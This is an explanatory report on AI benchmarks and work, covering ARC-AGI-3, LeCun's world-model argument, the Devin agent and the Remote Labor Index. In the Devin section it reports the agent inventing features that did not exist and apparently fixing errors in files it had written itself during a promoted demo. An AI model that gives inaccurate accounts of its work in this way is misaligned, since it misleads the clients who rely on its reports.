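| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | **81.2%** | – |

With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected an AI to need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game, but that expectation proved wrong in less than six months.

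Astra kept notes in its own shorthand. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, load and direction. In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, deal with the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. Those runs are a poor comparison with people because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

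The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. If they finished 42% of attempts, as on the public games, each finished game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of what Astra cost. The human cost per finished game would be higher on the hidden games, which are harder.

### How fast the earlier tests fell

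The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, used static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, and the two who tried the hidden set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. The test remained hard for AI for about five years, until models that reason at length before answering arrived in late 2024. OpenAI's o3 set the record that December.

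ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes each. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, sixteen months after the test's release. In December four competition teams passed 85% with systems that had to run offline. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, if the companies' memory features count. No model has passed 85% without them.

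### Did the low scores show an inability to learn?

OpenAI disputed the low scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A model takes the test through a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its moves and short visible notes. Once this record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn.

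OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material that the harness would have discarded. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The Decoder, an AI news site, compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but Opus 5 played the harder hidden games.

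The foundation answered that a truly general system should manage with a plain interface and decide for itself what to write down. It also objects to harnesses that people build for this test, because the score then partly reflects the builder's intelligence. Researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that let it search its own history with code. Its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they are general-purpose and any customer can use them. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

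Later results support OpenAI on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With its memory features on, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A person playing the game remembers their recent thoughts, and the products people use also let a model keep its earlier reasoning.

The scoring formula explains much less of the low scores. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so any level an agent finishes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model with a total of 0.5% can therefore have finished at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. The March models were getting stuck on levels rather than finishing them inefficiently. High scores were still possible with the standard harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with it eight months later. The early models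 were bad at exploring and at keeping useful notes, but their scores were still a poor guide to what they could learn when they could remember their own reasoning.

### Do the high scores show general learning?

The foundation suspects that companies' models did well on the first two tests partly through practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor said which colour each number stood for. It still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the test's colour code. This shows that the model had seen plenty of ARC material, but not necessarily the answers.

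A system can score well without being broadly capable. Faisal mentions a model that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch. It has 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is very small by current standards.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its hidden games are designed to use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. Memorising the public games would therefore be of little use, but a model might improve a lot by training on thousands of home-made games in the same format. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not cover what the model trained on. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition, in which teams build systems specifically for these games, with 72.56% on the 55 games that companies never see.

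Even if Astra had practiced in the format, it would still have had to work out each hidden game's rules for itself, and it did so in fewer moves than most of the people who finished. That is real learning of a limited kind. It is unknown whether this learning is efficient in Chollet's sense, because his measure also counts the experience a system brings with it. The test counts only moves within the game, not computing or earlier training.

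The foundation says that Astra is meaningful progress towards general learning, but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real-world situations. The foundation plans a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### What a score says about a job

The low ARC-AGI-3 scores of spring 2026 were a poor guide to which work AI could take over. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.18% and 1.5% in the same months that Claude came to write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that current models can automate work wherever they have enough knowledge of the field and can check exactly whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, so a model can be useful there and still do badly at an unfamiliar game. The paper also expects agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the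 economy, so citing the low scores as evidence that jobs are safe goes beyond what the paper claims.

A high score is only slightly more informative. It is relevant to one part of most jobs, learning to use something unfamiliar, such as new software or a client's odd filing system. But unlike most jobs, each game lasts minutes, has one right outcome, involves no colleagues or customers, and takes only a few extra moves to recover from a mistake.

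*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable 5.2, which led in the standard set-up. Tasks from one employer are a small sample, but they are much closer to a job than ARC-AGI-3's games are.

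## Animal intelligence and the argument that language models are not enough

The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and don't involve objects slipping or liquids spilling. Yann LeCun argues that language models, however large, will never cope with the physical world, where these things happen. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years there, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer, so he now has a financial interest in the argument, though he was making it long before he had a company.

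### LeCun's case

In November 2026, Elon Musk said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis marked the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that no robot comes close to an 8-year-old, "and let's not talk about cats". He also pointed out that no car can yet drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, even though car companies have billions of hours of data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice.

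The argument behind these comparisons goes roughly as follows:

1. To act sensibly in the physical world, a system has to predict what its actions will do.
2. It has to learn this mostly from sight and the other senses, because text leaves out most of what happens.
3. Language models learn by predicting every detail of their data, and this method fails on continuous, noisy signals such as video.
4. Making language models bigger will therefore not produce the intelligence of a cat, let alone a person.

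LeCun calls the missing part a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. In July he told a Paris conference that language models were "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

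The claim about agents is too sweeping, since GPT-6 Astra made and checked such predictions in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But it did so in a small grid world that it could describe exactly in code, and nobody can describe a kitchen that way.

LeCun does not doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He dislikes the term "general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he notes that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. He told the Brown audience that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

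### How much a child sees

LeCun supports the second step with a calculation. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, in its first four years. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and if each carries one byte a second, the brain receives 2 megabytes a second, or about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes over the four years. On a lecture slide from April, LeCun (2026) put the training text of a language model at 3 × 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 3 bytes each, that is 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, and a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to finish it.

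The result depends heavily on a guess about the optic nerve. In a Harvard lecture two years earlier, LeCun (2024) used a figure ten times higher:

| | 2024 lecture | 2026 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual data by age four | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Language model's training text | 0.2 × 10^14 | 0.9 × 10^14 |
| Child's data relative to the model's | about 50 times | about 1.2 times |

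So "50 times more data" has become "about the same amount".

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees at one moment is almost identical to what it saw a tenth of a second earlier. If the visual data could shrink tenfold and the text fourfold without losing anything useful, the child would have about half as much data as the model. LeCun regards this redundancy as an advantage, according to *Yann LeCun's Argument* (2026), digifella's notes on one of his talks. He is partly right, because a system that learns by filling in gaps needs clues in the surrounding data. That is a reason to think video is good material for learning, but it doesn't make bytes a better measure of how much there is to learn.

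A byte of text may also be more useful than a byte of visual data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that it took humanity tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to the equations of electromagnetism. He meant this as a criticism of deep learning, but it also means that a system that reads a physics textbook gets the result of that work in a few hundred kilobytes. People born blind also grow up just as intelligent without any of LeCun's 10^14 bytes, although they do have touch and hearing.

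Meta's V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun worked on, was trained on more than a million hours of video, according to The Decoder. That is over sixty times what a four-year-old has seen, yet the model understands the world less well than the child does. LeCun's remark about cars also suggests that more data isn't sufficient, since billions of hours of driving data have not been enough. If the volume of data isn't the obstacle, the learning method may be, which is LeCun's third step, or the difference may be that children don't start from nothing.

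### The falling pen

A pen held upright on its tip illustrates LeCun's objection to the method. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when released, but nobody can predict in which direction. A system that has to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel is penalized for getting the direction wrong, which it will do most of the time. If training rewards the smallest average error, the system's best prediction is a blur that averages all the directions in which the pen could fall.

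Language models avoid this problem because they can give a probability to every possible next token, and there are only about 100,000 of them. No system can list every possible image. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder f, turns a frame x into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor g, takes that summary and an action a, and predicts the summary of the next frame. Training reduces the difference between the two:

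error = ‖ g(f(x_t), a_t) − f(x_{t+1}) ‖

Because the comparison is between summaries, the encoder can leave out whatever it cannot predict. It might record that the pen will end up lying on the table but omit the direction. A robot that has to pick the pen up needs the direction, but it can look once the pen has landed. Earlier versions learned from video without any actions. Developers hid parts of the frames and trained V-JEPA to predict a summary of what was missing (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

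With this method, an encoder can reduce the error to zero without learning anything, by giving every frame the same summary. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by fixing the encoder in advance or adding a penalty that forces the summaries to differ.

A robot can then plan by encoding a picture of the goal, predicting where many sequences of actions would lead, and picking the sequence whose final summary is closest to the goal's. After one or more actions, it looks again and replans. LeCun contrasts this with language models, which mostly write out an answer without searching for the best one. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he grants that some systems now generate many answers and select among them, but calls this a primitive kind of search.

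The argument about pixels is less conclusive than it sounds. A video generator doesn't have to list every possible image, only produce one plausible continuation. If it shows the pen falling left on one try and right on the next, it has learned something true about pens. LeCun says that such systems merely invent plausible details. Other developers disagree, and some build world models that predict what a scene will look like, as Gamble describes in *AI for the Real World*. The Decoder gives a more practical argument for predicting summaries, which is speed. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan a robot's action, while Nvidia's generative model Cosmos needed four minutes.

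### Moravec's paradox and what animals are born with

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract thought is recent, and people do it badly and with effort.

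The paradox describes what researchers had achieved by the 1980s and is not a law. Machines now do well at some tasks that people find easy, such as recognising faces and transcribing speech.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the evolutionary part of this argument in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth and a colt can walk within hours, too soon for either to have learned the skill from scratch. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from wiring largely in place at birth, which learning then adjusts.

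However, the genome is too small to hold a full wiring diagram of the brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, each worth 2 bits, or 6 × 10^9 bits. The brain has about 10^14 connections among 10^11 neurons, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome can store. Zador argues that the genome instead stores compact rules for growing circuits, and that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules that work in many situations.

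If Zador is right, LeCun's comparison with a teenager learning to drive is misleading, because the 20 hours of practice come after 17 years of moving around and a much longer evolutionary preparation. It would be fairer to compare those 20 hours with the last, small stage of an AI system's training. Machines could still catch up under Zador's argument, because engineers can copy a trained network into every robot, whereas each squirrel has to grow its brain again from the genome.

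In 2023 Zador and 26 other researchers, including LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test". Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, while the new one is whether an artificial animal can deal with the physical world as well as the living one does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The proposal is more a research direction than a finished benchmark, because it has no fixed tasks or scoring rule for comparing systems over time.

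### Problems on paper

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, where LeCun is also a professor, looks at the other half of Moravec's paradox. He thinks current systems already beat most people on most problems that a person can solve on paper. Events in mathematics in 2026 suggest that, if anything, he understated their ability.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which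 a computer can check every step, and independent checkers had confirmed it by the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof.

Alpöge had a real part in the proof. By his own account, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he thought of combining two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work to a similar situation for the actual problem. From then on, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's steps went beyond his command of the mathematics.

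These results count against one of LeCun's claims. He told Manyika that developers have to train a language model for every situation it may meet, and that it produces nonsense in any other. Nobody could have trained Claude on a proof that didn't exist. His older argument that a model's errors pile up as it writes also looks weak given the 17 million correct lines, because a checker that catches errors can keep them from piling up.

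They weaken his main argument much less. Given Moravec's paradox, we would expect machines to prove theorems before they can tidy a bedroom. Lean can check exactly whether each step of a proof is right, and a failed proof breaks nothing, but tidying a bedroom has neither advantage. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

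### LeCun's approach on real robots

LeCun's rivals in robotics still use language models. A common type of robot controller, the vision-language-action model, starts as a network trained on images and text. Its developers then train it on recordings of robots until it outputs movements. One such model, π0.5 from the US company Physical Intelligence, directly tests LeCun's argument because it applies language-model technology to the kind of task he thinks that technology is unsuited to.

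Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, compared the two approaches on a real robot arm. They worked at Meta, LeCun's former employer, and trained a world model with 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of robot video, which happens to be close to a four-year-old's waking life. Their model received a picture of the goal, and its rivals received an instruction in words. The success rates were:

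| Task | RoboJEPA | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | **67%** | 5% | 22% |
| Lift an object | **50%** | 0% | 12% |
| Pick up an object and place it elsewhere | 27% | **53%** | 40% |

The world model did better on two tasks but worse on the hardest. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because a picture of the finished task is a more exact instruction than a sentence, and the two controllers may have failed at lifting because verbs such as "lift" are rare in the recordings used to adapt them. Larger versions of RoboJEPA generally did better, but the curve fitted to its prediction errors suggests that the researchers' basic recipe was close to the best it could do with the data they had. The robot also needed several seconds on multiple processors to work out a plan.

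*La-JEPA* (2026) combines a world model with an ordinary controller that copies demonstrations. On four tabletop tasks with a real arm, its average success was comparable to π0.5's, even though its controller had trained only on demonstrations of those tasks. It did best at pushing a T-shaped block into place, while π0.5 did best on the longest task, moving two plates from a rack to a table and then putting a spoon on one and a fork on the other.

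The work closest to LeCun's full vision comes from AMI Labs and New York University. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked several world models, each predicting further ahead in less detail than the one below and setting goals for it. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 73% of the time with three levels and 18% with one. The upper levels kept the robot's position and lost the details of its legs, much as LeCun had predicted. But when the simulated task was handling objects, the upper levels discarded little, and on one such task a third level made results worse, probably because the recordings were too short. Zhang and colleagues also checked plans against recordings of real robots, but did not move a real arm.

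LeCun's approach works, and on short laboratory tasks it is competitive with controllers built on language models, but it has not clearly beaten them. None of these systems comes close to matching a cat's abilities. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026), AMI Labs had announced no product, model or benchmark result by mid-November 2026. FutureSearch gave the company a 15% chance of beating the leading language-model systems on a recognised test before 2028.

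FutureSearch also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a set of questions about physical scenes, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of robot control. Both tests are easier than working in a real kitchen, but it is no longer fair to call these models "completely useless".

### Which jobs this protects

If LeCun is right, the safest workers are those who handle unfamiliar things in places not set up for machines, such as plumbers, home carers, removal crews, some warehouse workers and drivers on unfamiliar roads. The protection is weaker wherever an employer can simplify the surroundings. Epoch AI gives the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on car frames thousands of times, which it can do without a world model. Like the automatic elevators that replaced elevator operators, a robot can replace a worker without being as intelligent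 as a cat.

LeCun's argument gives software developers no reason to think their jobs are safe. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he accepts that language models are getting really good at generating code and will become more useful as a result. Call-centre agents and order takers also work mainly with language, although a noisy drive-through is closer to the messy signals he has in mind. If these jobs survive, it will be because AI is unreliable, the work includes other tasks or demand grows.

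Physical jobs are protected only until someone builds AI that can do them, which LeCun is trying to do. AMI Labs plans to work on industrial process control, automation and robotics, and its leaders expect to have something to sell in about five years. Controllers built on language models could also get there first. LeCun would then have been wrong about the method, but warehouse workers would be just as exposed to replacement.

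## Freelance projects: the Devin demonstration and the Remote Labor Index

Freelancers who work entirely on a screen lack the protection that physical work may offer. On websites like Upwork, clients post jobs and people bid for them, so the work already comes as separately priced projects, and a client who switches to AI doesn't have to dismiss anybody. In March 2024 a start-up released a video of its AI agent, Devin, doing one of these projects. In October 2025 researchers tested six agents on 240 of them for the Remote Labor Index and got a very different result.

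### Devin's Upwork job

Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described the start-up Cognition's agent, Devin, as able to carry out engineering tasks involving thousands of decisions and fix its own mistakes. Cognition (2024) also announced on Twitter that Devin had passed practical interviews at leading AI companies and had "even completed real jobs on Upwork".

The video showed Devin taking on a job from the site. A client wanted help running a published image-recognition program that finds road damage. Devin installed the program, worked through several errors and delivered some results.

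A month later, the programmer behind the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs compared the video with the original job advert and the program's code. 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying* reported his findings. The client had asked for instructions on setting the program up on a rented server, and Devin had written code instead. Some of the files Devin was fixing did not exist in the published program, so it had apparently written them itself and was repairing its own errors. The program's documentation already explained how to run it. The programmer did the job in about 36 minutes, while the times visible on screen suggested that Devin had taken more than six hours. The video did not show a client accepting the work or paying for it.

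He used AI coding tools himself, but he objected to the claims made for Devin. The video gave almost none of the information needed to judge a demonstration. Cognition had picked the job and did not say how many others Devin had tried.

Cognition also published a much more informative result, Devin's score on the SWE-bench benchmark. SWE-bench consists of real problems that users and developers reported in open-source software. A system solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. Devin solved 79 of the 570 problems it tried (13.86%) without help. The best earlier results were 1.96% without help and 4.80% for a model that the testers told which files to change. Devin's score was a big improvement, but it still failed on about six in seven problems.

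### What happened when customers tried it

Cognition opened Devin to all customers in December 2024. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, gave it 20 tasks at Answer.AI, a small research company. It succeeded at three, failed at 14 and had inconclusive results on three. Devin did well at copying data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. But when they asked it to put several applications on a hosting service in a way the service did not allow, it spent more than a day trying and made up features that did not exist. The researchers could not predict which tasks would work, and some that resembled early successes failed.

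An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had a similar experience, which he described in *Testing Devin* (2024). He spent $212 on ten tasks involving the company's chat application. Devin completed one of them, the simplest, and partly completed another.

These samples are small, and three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, both trials fit the 13.86% benchmark score that Cognition published on launch day, which was a better guide to Devin's performance than the video.

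The Liquid AI engineer kept his subscription anyway. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he writes that he learned to expect Devin to do 30–50% of a task and to finish the rest himself. He also learned to split large functions into small ones that Devin could test separately, because otherwise it might get stuck and keep making things worse.

### Devin and the RSA record

In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition used Devin to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit (about 862-bit) number from an old public challenge, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. This broke a public record that had stood since 2020. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large one. Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Steve Weis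 factored the challenge's 896-bit number later that month with help from Claude. Neither result threatens the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. The Devin agents helped him rewrite the slow parts to run on graphics chips, tune the settings and organise the computation. The work took about 4,900 days of chip time, which Lu valued at $414,000. Most of this went on sieving, the search for billions of numerical relations used to work out the factors. Lu estimates that sieving cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best publicly known methods, or roughly $320,000 instead of more than $3 million at his prices.

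The maker chose this project too. But anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, so the job was clearly done. It is much less clear how much of it Devin could have done without Lu.

The 2024 criticism was right about the video, and the customer trials nine months later confirmed that Devin was nowhere near replacing an engineer. But the criticism could not show how Devin would develop, because Cognition kept improving the product and the language models available to it also improved. Cognition's own *Devin annual performance review 2025* (2025) reports that customers accepted 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year earlier. Some of that rise may be due to customers learning which tasks to give Devin, as the Liquid AI engineer did.

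Coding benchmarks have also become more demanding. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a code change is good enough for the project to adopt, not just whether it passes the tests. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work AI can do from start to finish. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample included the client's brief, any files the client had supplied and the finished work. The researchers collected 550 projects this way, found others online,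 and kept 240 after checking and cleaning them. They published only ten of the projects, to stop AI developers from training on the test.

The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The freelancers reported the hours and costs themselves. One project was to make five short 3D animations advertising a pair of earbuds, and another was to make a browser game in which falling objects merge. Much of the sample is video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture.

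The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and the omissions matter for both developers and low-paid workers. Evaluators viewed everything through a web page, which ruled out back-end, desktop and mobile software. The index includes web pages and browser games, but not most of what developers do. It excludes customer service because that requires talking to customers. The researchers also left out most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. That exclusion made the initial scores lower than they would have been for freelance work as a whole.

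Each AI agent received the brief and the files and was told not to ask questions. Human evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Small flaws did not count against the AI if the freelancer's work had similar ones. Three evaluators decided each result by majority vote, and each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that passed.

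The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They rechecked every success, and when they re-evaluated 50 randomly chosen projects, they found no good work that the evaluators had rejected. The error rate could still be as high as 5.8% after 50 checks without an error, so the best agent's true score could have been as high as about 8%. The evaluators also knew which version was the AI's, and their training had covered typical AI faults, which may have made them stricter.

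### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the first tests in 2025. The November 2026 scores come from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the model with the highest score.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | October 2025 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
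| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | **41.3%** |

Manus, an agent from a start-up of the same name, succeeded on six of the 240 projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two, so the ranking of the 2025 agents means very little. The projects Manus completed were also cheap, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

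In 2025 the evaluators commented on about 400 pieces of AI work. They found that 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. In 14.8% the parts did not match; for example, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Some pieces had more than one fault. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image-making, report writing and code for interactive charts. Manus, for instance, made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for a food company.

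A month before the index came out, OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared AI and human work on each task without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the humans, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. GDPval's tasks mostly ask for documents, slides and spreadsheets. The index's projects take more than twice as long on average, and agents often have to look at a video or 3D model to check their work. Mazeika and colleagues thought many of the failures happened because agents couldn't do this.

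The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took 13 months. If Anthropic's test used the full set, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of the 240 projects, and random variation alone would put its true rate somewhere between 35% and 48%. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that 2.5% was not a lasting limit on AI. Higher spending may have contributed. The 2025 agents used only $2.34 of computing per project on average, and the tested systems all stopped before reaching $30.

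### When an AI attempt saves money

A client doesn't need AI to succeed every time. The client can let AI try first, check the result, and hire a freelancer if it is no good. Let H be the freelancer's price, C the cost of one AI attempt plus checking, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. The client always pays C and pays H only when the attempt fails, so the expected cost is

C + (1 − p) × H

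Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and an AI attempt plus checking costs $50. At a success rate of 2.5%, the expected cost of trying AI first is 50 + 0.975 × 200 = $245, which is more than the freelancer's fee. At 41.3%, it is 50 + 0.587 × 200, or about $167, a saving of 16%. The client breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of the attempt and checking divided by the freelancer's fee, here 50/200 = 25%. By this calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%, would still lose the client a little money, and Claude Fable 5.2 would save some.

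The result is sensitive to the cost of checking. If checking takes longer and C rises to $90, the break-even point rises to 45% and even Claude Fable 5.2 costs more than hiring the freelancer directly. The evaluators for the index needed only 11.4 minutes, which is less than $10 at $50 an hour, but they could compare the output with the freelancer's finished work, which a real client would not have. The 2025 faults were also easy to spot, and Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as the work gets better.

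The cost of an attempt also varies a lot. On FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its "high" setting, according to Franzen, and $44.70 at its maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the next setting down. An attempt at the maximum setting would leave about $5 of the $50 for checking.

Unnoticed faults can cost even more. Suppose the client misses one bad result in ten, and each missed one later costs $1,000, perhaps because a printer has run off thousands of faulty leaflets. Each failed attempt then costs 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $280 on average, instead of $200.

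| Success rate | AI first, basic case | Checking costs $40 more | One bad result in ten missed, at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $245 | $285 | $323 |
| 21% | $208 | $248 | $271 |
| 41.3% | **$167** | $207 | $214 |

Only one of these nine cases costs less than the freelancer's $200. If one bad result in ten goes undetected, Claude Fable 5.2 saves money only when a missed fault costs less than about $755.

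Other changes to the assumptions favour AI. A failed attempt may still be useful, as the Liquid AI engineer found with Devin. If a freelancer can use the failed draft and charge 30% less, trying AI first costs about $187 even at a success rate of 2.5%. It also helps to know which projects suit AI. Suppose that it succeeds at 80% of one half of a client's projects and 2.6% of the other half, for an average of 41.3%. A client who gives AI only the first half pays an average of $145 per project, compared with $167 if they try AI on every project. To save this money, the client must be able to tell the two halves apart, and the team at Answer.AI could not tell which tasks would suit Devin.

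If clients let AI try first at a 41.3% success rate, freelancers would get 59 of every 100 projects they get now. Clients would have to commission 70% more projects to keep freelancers as busy as before, which is a lot to expect from a 16% fall in cost. Freelancers might recover some of the lost income by being paid to check the AI's work. This calculation covers a single kind of work and uses assumed prices, but it shows that AI could reduce the demand for freelancers well before it can do most of their projects.

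### What the projects leave out

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects, which makes it much closer to paid work than most benchmarks. But even freelancers do more than complete projects from a written brief, and employees do much more.

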